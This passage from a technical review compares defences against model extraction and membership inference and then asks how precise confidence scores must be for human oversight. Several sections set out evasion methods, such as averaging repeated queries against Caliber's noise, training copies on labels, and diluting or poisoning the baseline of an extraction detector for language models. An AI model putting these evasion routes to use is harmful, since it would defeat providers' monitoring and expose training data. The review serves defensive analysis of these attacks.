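2. For each query, it estimates which classes would harm the stand-in most if it came to believe in them slightly more.
3. It raises the scores of those classes relative to the others.
4. It limits the change so that the top class always stays on top.

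Without the limit, the defence hurt the provider more than the copier. At one setting on CIFAR-100, the original lost 12.2 percentage points of accuracy and the copy only 5.9. With the limit, the original's accuracy didn't change, and the strongest setting gave these results:

| Data | Copy from true scores | Copy from altered scores | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |
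| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |

ADS-C badly damages a copy made by someone who trusts the scores, but someone who knows about the defence can train on the labels instead and lose almost nothing. Returning only labels would have limited informed copiers just as much, without giving anyone false probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh report that ADS-C does not reduce the original model's accuracy at all, but acknowledge that it harms users who need the full distribution, for example to estimate risk.

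### Caliber and flagged accounts

Caliber, the defence from Wang and colleagues, can change the label as well as the scores, so an attacker cannot avoid it by using only labels. The provider applies it only to accounts it suspects of copying the model, and chooses how much accuracy each account should keep, say 75% of the normal level. Caliber then adds enough random noise to each logit to lower the accuracy to that level.

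Models need different amounts of noise because their logits have different scales. Caliber therefore measures S, the median gap between the top two logits on a set of test inputs, and expresses the noise variance σ² relative to it as v = σ²/S². When the provider fitted the relationship between v and accuracy separately for each model, accuracy came within about 1% of the target on average in tests on more than 30 combinations of model and data.

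At the defence's 75% setting, a CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 47.2%. Copies trained on its noisy scores reached 49.3% to 51.5%, compared with about 60% without the defence. The copies were more accurate than the defended classifier because its errors on different pictures partly cancelled out during training.

An attacker can also send the same picture several times and average the scores. If each answer contains fresh noise, the variance after M queries is σ²/M. Wang and colleagues prove that no method of combining the answers can guarantee a smaller average squared error. To bring the noise down from v to a usable level v_use, the attacker needs at least this many queries per input:

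M ≥ v / v_use

In the experiment, querying each picture 4 times raised the copy's accuracy from 50.0% to 56.9%, and querying it 16 times raised accuracy to 60.4%, almost the same as with no defence. For 25,000 pictures, 16 queries each adds up to 400,000 queries. The provider can block this by always adding the same noise to the scores for the same picture, which kept the copy at 50.3% even after 16 repeats. The attacker would then have to send slightly altered versions of each picture to get new noise.

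The bound applies only to recovering the true scores for one input. A copier doesn't need those scores, since it can learn from thousands of different inputs at once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that finding a lower bound on the number of queries needed for extraction is still an open problem. Their evidence that Caliber makes copying harder comes from experiments with ordinary distillation, so a better attack could make it easier.

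Caliber's protection also depends on giving wrong answers to real accounts. At the 75% setting, it changed about 43% of all labels on CIFAR-100, and 73% of labels for the fifth of pictures where the model was least sure. The provider can't reliably tell a copier from a heavy legitimate user, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it could flag accounts more readily if it didn't have to ban them.

Suppose the flagged account belongs to a hospital that uses the model to sort scans, or to an auditor who sends thousands of varied inputs to look for faults. The hospital would get wrong answers most often on its most uncertain cases, and the noise could make a wrong answer look confident enough that no doctor reviews it. The auditor would measure 47% accuracy in a model that is 64% accurate. Repeating a query wouldn't expose the problem if the noise is fixed for each input, whereas a ban would at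 least show both users that something was wrong.

Wang and colleagues say providers should check whether their detector treats some groups unfairly and should keep Caliber out of safety-critical uses. But a company that sells general API access may not know which customers have such uses. It would have to exempt those customers before its detector flags them, because they may never discover that they need to appeal.

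### Differentially private training

Since labels can reveal membership, a reliable defence has to change what the model learns from each record. The simplest way is to reduce overfitting. Shokri and colleagues did this with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters during training. On the shopping data, one setting raised test accuracy from 66% to 72% and reduced the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77%. A stronger penalty reduced the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but test accuracy fell to 63%.

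A model can perform better on new data and still leak more. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model on shifted copies of its training images, which raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7%. Their attack that used shifted images became more successful because the model had learned those versions too.

Differentially private training guarantees a limit on how well any membership attack can work, whether the attacker uses exact scores, labels or a method not yet invented. This limit, set by ε, applies to the model itself and therefore to everything it returns.

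Training with this guarantee can make a model much less accurate. On models trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, Choquette-Choo and colleagues could match the accuracy of ordinary training only with an ε above 100. That allows a likelihood ratio of e^100, a number with 44 digits, so the formal guarantee is practically meaningless. Lower values of ε made the attacks less successful but greatly reduced accuracy. The best compromise was to train a model on public data first and use private training only to adapt it to the sensitive records, which protected them with little loss of accuracy. These experiments date from 2020 and used very small training sets, so they don't show how much accuracy private training loses today.

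Private training doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every parameter to zero, which is perfectly private because no record affects the result. If the bank used it, all four of the competitor's queries would return 0.5, a logit of 0, and the competitor would correctly conclude that every weight is zero. A more useful private model is just as easy to copy. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead apply differential privacy to the parameters, so that no one could tell from the answers which of several similar models produced them, but they don't work out how to do this.

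### The defences compared

| Defence | Asset protected | Remaining attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to two or three decimals | Some decision trees; other models slightly | Solve equations with more or better-chosen queries | Tramèr and colleagues: copies still far better than from labels alone |
| Top classes only, or one decimal | Training records, barely | Shadow models | Shokri and colleagues: accuracy on shopping data fell from 92% to 89% at most |
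| Labels only | Parameters of simple models; training records, partly | Search for the decision boundary | Tramèr and colleagues: up to 100 times more queries; Choquette-Choo and colleagues: membership attack as accurate as with scores |
| MemGuard | Training records, against attacks that rely on scores | Membership inference from labels | Choquette-Choo and colleagues: 87.4% accuracy on shopping data despite the defence |
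| ADS-C | The model, against copiers who trust the scores | Train the copy on labels | Ullah and Khojasteh: 81.6% from labels, 81.4% with no defence |
| Caliber | The model, against flagged accounts | Average over repeated or similar inputs; avoid detection | Wang and colleagues: 16 queries per input undo fresh noise |
| Differentially private training | Training records | Model extraction; inversion of newly submitted records | Choquette-Choo and colleagues: attacks reduced, with a loss of accuracy; Tramèr and colleagues: a private model can still be copied |

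## What do limits on explanations prevent, and what do they cost?

A provider can make its explanations less precise, limit how many it gives, watch for suspicious requests or change how it trains the model. Each measure stops some attacks, but usually covers only some of the ways an attacker can get an explanation. Several also make explanations worse for the people who need them.

### Five ways to get an explanation

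Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five routes, each of which needs its own controls:

| How the attacker gets the explanation | Example | What can close the route |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | A competitor asks the bank to explain made-up applications | Less detailed explanations; limits per customer |
| The attacker derives it from predictions | A competitor runs LIME against a service that explains nothing | Limits on predictions and scores |
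| Someone else's explanation leaks | A thief finds an applicant's refusal report | Access controls, encryption, early deletion |
| Privileged access | An insider calculates how much each training record influenced the model | Restricted access to training files, including for auditors |
| The provider publishes a general explanation | A bank releases a simple model that imitates its real one | Privacy tests before release |

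Switching explanations off stops attackers from using the ones a system returns, but attackers can still derive their own. In one set of attacks on image classifiers, copiers who did this kept part of the advantage that returned explanations would have given them. Deleting records early protects applicants from leaks, but it gives them less evidence if they contest a decision later.

### Why protecting the scores isn't enough

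MemGuard alters confidence scores to mislead membership attacks, but it doesn't change the explanations returned with them. Oksuz and colleagues report that attacks guided by LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against it, meaning that a random member scored higher than a random non-member at least 87% of the time. In *TIER*, Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026) ran the same kind of attack on a CIFAR-100 classifier. With SHAP explanations, the attack was right 85% of the time with or without MemGuard.

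Oksuz and colleagues blame the unprotected explanations, but the explanations may not be the only reason, since attacks of this kind work fairly well even without them.

Blurring only the explanations has the same weakness, because an attacker can use the scores instead. A provider that returns both has to test them against an attacker who uses both.

### Noise, clipping and masking

Ben Hmida and colleagues tried to remove the signs of membership from the explanations themselves. For methods without adjustable settings, such as saliency maps, they change the numbers in three steps:

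1. Clip extreme values, so that no pixel stands out too much.
2. Mask the weakest values by setting them to zero.
3. Add random noise.

For explanation methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME and SHAP, the software searches for settings that give low leakage and stable explanations. Dividing a picture into fewer, larger segments, for example, makes SHAP leak less.

They report that this cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of utility of at most 3.3%. Some explanations still leaked a lot:

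| Explanation method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 5.2% → 0.1% | 18.8% → 0.0% | 5.8% → 0.0% |
| SHAP | 5.0% → 0.0% | 11.8% → 0.1% | 28.8% → 0.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.9% → 0.3% | 16.4% → 4.0% | 43.5% → 15.9% |
| Anchors | 45.4% → 14.2% | 43.3% → 20.0% | 80.8% → 0.0% |

*Share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, before and after the changes.*

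The utility figure is weak evidence that the explanations are still right. Ben Hmida and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and counted lower sensitivity as higher utility. They also tried measuring how well explanations match the model's behaviour, but dropped this measure because its values varied too much between methods. The 3.3% matches the average rise in sensitivity across the 8 of 45 tests where it rose.

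Random noise can improve an explanation's sensitivity score, where lower is better. For saliency maps of traffic signs, noise alone lowered sensitivity by 88%, while masking alone raised it by 114%. However, a map that never changed would get a perfect score even if it marked the wrong pixels.

There is also some doubt about what the attack was detecting. When the researchers retrained the CIFAR-100 model with differential privacy instead, the attack on Anchors found 62% of members, up from 43%. The privacy guarantee was too weak (ε = 10) to rule out such a rise, but the rise adds to the suspicion that the attack was partly distinguishing between two sources of pictures. If so, some of the measured reduction may not be a reduction in membership leakage.

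### Why noise can hurt applicants more than attackers

Adding noise to explanations may do even less to prevent model copying. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that trains a copy of a model on its predictions and Grad-CAM or LIME explanations. Small, deliberately misleading changes to the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on images of house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

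Suppose the bank in the loan example adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each SHAP value. The refused applicant's true values are −0.2 for income, −0.3 for debt and −0.2 for years in job. In about 37% of explanations, the noise would make income or years in job, instead of debt, look like the main reason for the refusal.

A competitor who asks about one application with every feature at 0 and another with every feature at 1 would still learn each weight with a typical error of only 0.14, and more queries would reduce the error further. Someone who had worked out the weights and averages and had the applicant's noisy report could calculate the applicant's debt with a typical error of 0.03. The applicant needs to compare values that are close together, while the attackers can choose inputs that are far apart or divide the noise by a large weight.

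### Training the model to leak less

Sharma and colleagues' defence, TIER, changes the model instead of the explanation. They found that when they masked the pixels that mattered most, a model's predictions changed more for training pictures than for new ones. TIER reduces this difference during training:

1. Use the gradient to find the most important pixels in a training picture.
2. Mask the top 5%, 10% and 20% of them.
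3. Penalise the model if its predictions change a lot, or if its confidence falls by very different amounts for different pictures.

With TIER, the attack's accuracy fell from 62–87% to 52–60% across five data sets and seven explanation methods. On traffic signs, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attacks found 12% to 37% of members without TIER and at most 0.15% with it. Because TIER changes the model, it can help whether the service returns the explanation or the attacker derives it.

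However, members and non-members still differed. With 10% of pixels masked, predictions now changed less for training pictures than for new ones. The difference between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), rose from 0.5 before the defence to 0.9 after it. An attacker who trains shadow models with TIER could therefore look for the reversed pattern.

TIER lowered accuracy from 48% to 42% on CIFAR-100, from 84% to 77% on CIFAR-10, and by one to three points on the other data sets. Differentially private training did much worse in the same tests, reaching 14% accuracy on CIFAR-100 even at an ε of 100.

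TIER also made the explanations less faithful. Sharma and colleagues measured how well the importance an explanation assigns to pixels correlates with their effect on the model's score. This correlation was already weak without TIER, at 0.02 to 0.11 on average, and fell to between −0.07 and 0.04 with it. Yet most of the maps still looked much like those from the undefended model. A doctor could see a plausible map that highlights the right part of the scan but gives almost no information about which pixels influenced the result.

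### Private explanations and counterfactuals

If an explanation uses only the outputs of a differentially private model, it cannot weaken the guarantee for the training records. But many explanation tools also use data directly. SHAP needs reference records to calculate its averages, and some counterfactual tools search the training data. Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Patel and others that protects this extra data separately.

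Ezzeddine and colleagues trained their brainwave model with differential privacy but built the counterfactual tool from the original records, which the guarantee did not cover. At an ε of 3, giving the attacker counterfactuals raised the membership attack's accuracy from 27% to 79%. This increase overstates their effect, because an attacker who is right 27% of the time on a yes-or-no question could be right 73% of the time by reversing every answer.

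Private training lowered the brainwave model's accuracy from 96% to 87% at an ε of 3, and to 82% at an ε of 1. The average distance to a counterfactual hardly changed, so people would not have needed to change much more to get a different result.

A provider can also make the counterfactual tool private. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) trained a network to produce counterfactuals and added noise during its training. They then tried to copy a credit model with 50 to 200 random queries. The copies' fidelity was 83% to 87% with ordinary counterfactuals and 60% to 75% with private ones, which was close to the results without any counterfactuals.

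On housing data, a copy trained with private counterfactuals had a fidelity of at most 68%, compared with 75% for a copy trained without any counterfactuals. An attacker who noticed this could ignore the counterfactuals. The privacy guarantee covers only the records used to train the tool and doesn't limit what a counterfactual reveals about the decision boundary, so the only evidence of protection against copying comes from these experiments.

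### Advice that no longer leads to approval

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano acknowledge that protecting privacy lowers the quality of counterfactuals, though they consider the result acceptable. For a loan applicant, the most important question is whether following a counterfactual's advice leads to approval.

The refused applicant needs to reduce debt from 0.4 to about 0.267. If the bank adds noise that is equally likely to raise or lower this target, it will refuse half of the people who follow the advice exactly. The bank could add a safety margin by aiming for a debt of 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04, the advice would then fail about 5% of the time, but applicants would typically have to pay off 50% more than they need to.

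The bank could also test each noisy suggestion on the model and discard those that would fail. Applicants would then get advice that works, unless the bank changes the model in the meantime. But a competitor would learn that every suggestion is on the approval side of the boundary.

Returning one suggestion instead of several reveals less about the model without making the suggestion wrong. But if the suggestion is to pay off debt, an applicant who can't do that would not learn that a higher income would also be enough for approval. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Pawelczyk and others warn that private training can also make recourse harder to follow, because it may move the decision boundary.

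### Which attacks would a limit stop?

Explanation throttling works only if the attack needs more explanations than an ordinary customer. Suppose a bank gives each applicant up to five explanations a month, and a cloud service gives each business customer up to 1,000. An attacker who wants to finish within a month would need this many accounts:

| Attack | Explanations | Accounts at the bank | Accounts at the cloud service |
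|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model, from a gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-class linear model, from a pair of counterfactuals | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Small digit classifier, from gradients (95% accuracy) | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit model, from counterfactuals (about 80% fidelity) | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Breast cancer model, guided by LIME or SHAP | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| Forest of 100 trees, from nearest counterfactuals (exact copy) | 130 | 26 | 1 |
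| Census model, from counterfactuals (about 93% fidelity) | 1,000 | 200 | 1 |
| Photo classifier, from gradients without real photos (90% accuracy) | 10 million | 2 million | 10,000 |

The cloud service's limit stops only the last attack, and might not stop even that, since Anthropic has described a single network with more than 20,000 accounts. The bank's limit is more useful if the bank checks each applicant's identity, but neither limit would protect the loan model.

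For membership inference, a limit on explanations mainly reduces how many people an attacker can test, because the attack based on the distance to a counterfactual needs only one explanation per person. A limit also doesn't stop attackers from using leaked reports or deriving explanations from predictions.

A strict limit would also cut audits short. An auditor needs 299 explanations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1 of every 100. With five explanations, the chance is about 5%. But 299 is more than twice the number of explanations it took to copy the 100-tree forest exactly, so no single limit for all customers could both allow this audit and prevent that attack.

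### Detecting suspicious queries

A provider can instead look for query patterns that suggest copying. PRADA, which Juuti and others introduced in 2019, measures how far each new query is from the most similar earlier one. In ordinary use these distances tend to follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when an account's distances no longer do. It was designed for attacks that send many artificial queries, and Aïvodji and colleagues point out that an attack with few counterfactual queries can look like normal use. An attacker can also split the queries among several accounts, leaving too few in each to show a pattern.

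Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look at the combined traffic of many accounts instead. Their detector is for language models and works in four steps:

1. Turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Compare a batch of 1,500 new queries with batches of past queries from ordinary users.
3. Calculate the average similarity within the new batch, add the average similarity within the old batch, and subtract twice the average similarity between them. The result is near zero if both contain the same kinds of queries.
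4. Raise an alarm if the result is higher than in 95% of comparisons between two ordinary batches.

The detector raised false alarms for 0.3% of ordinary batches and caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of batches when 10% of the queries came from an attacker, and 59.0% when 5% did. An older method caught 70.5% at the 5% level but raised false alarms for 14.2% of ordinary batches. When Liu and colleagues applied PRADA in its original form to text, it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, so it did not usefully distinguish between them.

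Pooling accounts makes it harder for an attacker to hide by opening more accounts, but the attacker's queries can still go undetected among other users' queries. In a test on five of the fourteen data pairs, the detector caught 74.4% of batches with 5% attack queries when the batch size was 1,500, but only 1.2% when it was 100. Copying the 100-tree forest takes 130 queries, or about 9% of one 1,500-query batch. If the attacker spread them evenly over ten such batches, they would make up less than 1% of each, far below the lowest share that Liu and colleagues tested.

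A patient attacker might also corrupt the detector's baseline for normal traffic. When 1% of the past queries came from an attacker, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% did, detection fell to 0.3%, and the detector flagged 62.7% of ordinary batches.

Attackers can also choose less conspicuous queries, though this may make the copy worse. In one test, doing so reduced detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks that use explanations. Such attacks may need too few queries to change the overall pattern.

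An alarm flags the whole batch, so the provider still has to work out which accounts are responsible. The provider could easily suspect an auditor, who may change one feature at a time across hundreds of applications, much as someone copying the model does.

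## Do human overseers need precise confidence numbers?

A person judging a single case probably needs only a rounded score. Deciding which cases a person should check requires more precise scores, and noticing that a model is getting worse can too. The evidence for this is indirect. A literature search found no experiment that showed people the same scores at different levels of precision, such as "83.4%", "8 out of 10" and "fairly sure", though one may exist.

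Most studies don't test whether people need precise confidence numbers. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) and *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compare predictions with and without a measure of confidence, and *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compares scores that are too high with scores that are too low.

### Scores out of ten

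In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in census records earned more than $50,000. Each worker made 40 predictions and, after each one, chose between their own answer and a model's. Half of the workers saw the model's confidence, which the researchers had rounded to a message that the model was right "N times out of 10" on similar people.

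Workers who didn't see the model's confidence chose its answer about equally often whether that confidence was high or low. Those who saw it relied on the model much more when it was above 80%. One digit of confidence was therefore enough to help people tell strong predictions from weak ones.

But the workers' final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases the model found hard were also hard for people, so workers who rejected an uncertain prediction had no better answer to replace it with. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Showing the confidence score to more decimal places would not have given the workers the knowledge they lacked. The study was also small enough to miss a modest gain.

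In a second experiment, nine workers saw SHAP values as a bar chart instead of the model's confidence score. The chart didn't help them tell when to trust the model, and it didn't improve their accuracy.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test of explanations, in which 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The researchers picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people could not do best by simply deferring to the AI or ignoring it.

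Some participants worked alone and others saw the AI's answer and confidence. Further groups also saw explanations, such as highlighted phrases that supported the answer. Each group had about 100 people. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw its answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%.

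Explanations did not significantly improve performance on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person were no better overall than the AI's own on either set of reviews.

On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less.

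People may therefore lose little accuracy on individual cases like these if a provider limits explanations. Explanations can still expose a fault in the model as a whole, as they did with the huskies and wolves. The study can't show how much the confidence scores contributed, because no group saw the AI's answer without them.

### The same confidence for every case

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried exaggerating the confidence of the advice they showed people. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or a person's income. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice as a second mark, and could then move their own.

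The researchers used earlier participants' behaviour to choose a formula that would make people's final answers as good as possible. If L is the logit of the advice's confidence in its own answer, the formula is:

confidence shown = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α × L + β)))

The adjustment never changes the recommended answer, but with α and β both set to 1, for example, it raises a confidence of 60% to 80% and one of 90% to 96%.

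In tests with 50 people per task, exaggerated advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks in Britain, final accuracy was higher with exaggerated advice than with the original advice, by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

An additional experiment came closer to testing what happens without precise scores. It used the paintings again, and two of its four groups saw the same confidence for every answer:

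| Confidence shown | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, roughly calibrated | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Exaggerated | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always moderate | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always high | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The adjusted gain groups answers by how sure people were at first and gives every group equal weight. This makes the comparison fairer but gives rare starting answers a lot of influence. Without the adjustment, the gain was 10.2 points with the original scores and 11.2 with the constant high ones, which is practically the same. At the least, people got no visible benefit from scores that varied with the case.

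Confidence may still be useful. The advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, so anyone who copied all of it would have beaten every group in the table, and any display that made people follow it more was likely to help them. If people and the model were equally accurate, following the advice more often could do harm, and knowing when to follow it would matter more.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their displays can mislead users and say the method isn't ready for practical use. The best display may also depend on its purpose. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) presented probabilities from the same AI, which was about 94% accurate, in three ways, then tested people's judgement without the AI. It concludes that the probabilities that best describe the model aren't necessarily the best for people to learn from.

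### Why a perfectly calibrated score can mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that calibrated scores can lead even a sensible person to the wrong decisions. The problem arises when the person knows something that the model doesn't. Imagine 200 patients, whom a model scores at either 40% or 60% for a disease. A doctor has already examined them and formed an opinion:

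| Doctor's opinion | Model's score is 40% | Model's score is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Probably healthy | 5 of 50 ill (10%) | 30 of 50 ill (60%) |
| Probably ill | 35 of 50 ill (70%) | 30 of 50 ill (60%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 ill (40%) | 60 of 100 ill (60%) |

The bottom row shows that the model is perfectly calibrated. The doctor's opinion is informative too, since 65% of the patients she thinks are ill really are, compared with 35% of the others. Suppose treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 65%. She should then treat the patients she suspects are ill when the model gives them 40%, but not when it gives them 60%. Nobody who takes a higher score as stronger evidence of disease would do that, even if the model returned more decimal places, such as 40.00% and 60.00%.

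The remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence. The doctor would give her opinion first, and the system would then show her the share of similar past patients who were ill. For patients she suspected, scores of 40% and 60% would become 70% and 60%. The method sorts scores into bands, deliberately giving up some precision to make the score more useful to her.

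They checked the theory against 15,063 existing answers to the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone on only one task, recognising cities, where the scores fitted people's own confidence best. But there were only four tasks, and they also differed in other ways.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), they followed this up with an experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. They then saw an AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, but the researchers controlled which cards people saw, so the AI's confidence matched people's own more closely in some groups than in others.

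When people's first guess was bad, those in the better-fitting groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often, but they had also seen different cards. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw the same kind of cards as the worst-fitting group, with only the scores changed. Recalibrating the scores to people's own confidence improved final guesses by about 2 points, and the evidence was strong only where the first guess was already right.

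The original scores took only 12 different values, so the results don't show how people would use more precise scores. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think that more bands, or more data for the recalibration, might increase the benefit.

### Lists of possible answers

Prediction sets contain no numbers and show uncertainty only coarsely, through their length. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested them in a randomised trial. Participants identified objects photographed from odd angles, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. They got no help, the model's top three answers, or a prediction set. Neither kind of list included scores or a ranking.

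People were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with the top three answers on all three tasks, although both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. The prediction sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, so it's hard to tell whether people used the length as a warning or just had fewer wrong answers to choose from. People weren't always faster with prediction sets than without help.

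The trial didn't compare prediction sets with probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is unclear even in theory. If a vet sees {husky, wolf}, the probabilities could be 67% and 24%, or 50% and 45%. The difference may matter if mistaking a wolf for a husky is dangerous, but the set doesn't show it.

### Putting confidence into words

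Users of language models usually see no score and have to judge an answer by its wording. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. The answers came from three models by OpenAI and Google, and 50% to 63% were correct.

People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. The models' own probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but people couldn't see them.

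The researchers then had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, each in three lengths. Matching the wording to the model's real confidence made people's estimates more accurate and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. A service could do this without revealing the token probabilities. But no group saw numeric probabilities, so the study doesn't show that three levels of wording work as well as a percentage.

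### Evidence from medicine

Most of these participants were online workers without special training, and medical studies don't yet provide the missing evidence about trained users. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reread breast scans with an AI's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. No group reread the scans without AI, so a second look alone may have made the trainees more confident.

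*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat. Average trust was 4.95 for a familiar clinical checklist, 4.65 for an AI shown with information about its performance, and 4.62 for an AI shown with feature attributions. Because the AI was always right, the experiment couldn't test whether either display helped people reject bad advice. Neither medical study varied the precision of a score.

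### Deciding one case

Rounding a confidence score affects a decision only when the score is near the point where a person would decide differently. Suppose a doctor orders a second scan whenever a model's confidence is below 90%. If the service rounds to the nearest 10%, scores of 86% and 94% both become 90%, and she can't tell them apart. At worst, she skips the second scan when the chance of a mistake is 15%, although she meant to order one whenever it was above 10%.

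Rounding confidence scores loses little for most decisions, but the loss can be serious when mistakes must be very rare. Scores of 95% and 99.9% both round to 100% to the nearest 10%, although the model would be wrong 1 time in 20 at the first score and 1 in 1,000 at the second. Error-rate bands labelled "about 1 in 10", "1 in 100" and "1 in 1,000" would suit a doctor who needs to tell these scores apart better than evenly spaced percentages.

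### Setting a referral threshold

A hospital that uses selective prediction must decide which cases to refer to a doctor. If the decision depends only on the score, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez note that a simple threshold on a calibrated score is the best possible rule. Choosing it takes more detail than applying it. Suppose the model reads 1,000 scans a day and returns only three bands:

| Confidence | Scans | Wrong answers |
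|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 20 |
| Medium | 300 | 45 |
| High | 650 | 13 |

Doctors have time to check 200 scans. They check all 50 in the low-confidence band and a random 150 from the medium band, and find about 42 of the 78 mistakes. With exact scores, they could check the less certain half of the medium band instead. If that half contains 30 of the band's 45 mistakes, they would find 50 mistakes in total. Without any scores, they would check 200 scans at random and find about 16 mistakes.

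The bands keep most of the benefit, and would keep all of it if the boundary fell exactly at the 200th scan. But that boundary would be in the wrong place as soon as a doctor was off sick and fewer scans could be reviewed. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs finer scores than the doctor who receives a referred scan. When software applies the threshold, the doctor may not need a score at all.

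Precision can't make up for a confidence score that separates right and wrong answers badly. A language model that gave every answer a confidence of 75% and was right 75% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for choosing which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews methods of measuring confidence in realistic factual questions and reports that a right answer typically gets a higher score than a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time.

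In the paper's example, reducing errors from 25% to 5% means discarding over half of the valid answers. Out of 100 answers, the system could keep at most about 37 right ones and 2 wrong ones, leaving people to handle the other 61.

### Noticing drift

None of these experiments tested whether people notice drift, meaning changes in a model's inputs or accuracy over time. Participants judged at most about 50 cases each, with a system that stayed the same. Arithmetic suggests that coarse scores are often enough for detecting it, because rounding errors mostly cancel out over many cases. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, rounding them to one decimal place adds about 2% to their variance, so a supervisor would need about 2% more cases to measure the average equally well.

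Overseers can also use confidence bands to monitor for changes. If the share of cases in the low band rises from 5% to 8% over 1,000 cases, the change is easy to detect because chance would typically move the share by only 0.7 percentage points.

Rounding hides drift when nearly all scores fall into one band, which is common with overconfident networks. Suppose all a model's scores are between 95% and 100%, and the average falls from 99% to 96%. If the model is calibrated, it now makes four times as many mistakes, but every score still rounds to 100%. Bands that each contained an equal share of past cases would reveal the change.

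A model can also get worse while its confidence stays the same. Supervisors can discover this only by comparing its answers with what later turned out to be true, and they can do that with confidence bands or even words. If answers marked "fairly sure" were right 85% of the time last year and 78% this year, something has changed. This comparison works only if the label keeps the same meaning. A provider that adjusts its wording to improve users' decisions could make the two years' records impossible to compare.

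The displays that did well in the painting experiment would work badly for monitoring a model. A constant high score would stay the same however far the model's actual confidence fell, and exaggeration would push many different scores close to 100%. A hospital that showed altered scores to its doctors would have to keep the original ones for whoever monitors the model.

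## Which automatic safety checks need the full output distribution?

Few automatic safety checks need the full output distribution. Most need only one precise number for each answer, usually the highest probability. Some checks for unfamiliar inputs work better with information that even the full distribution doesn't contain.

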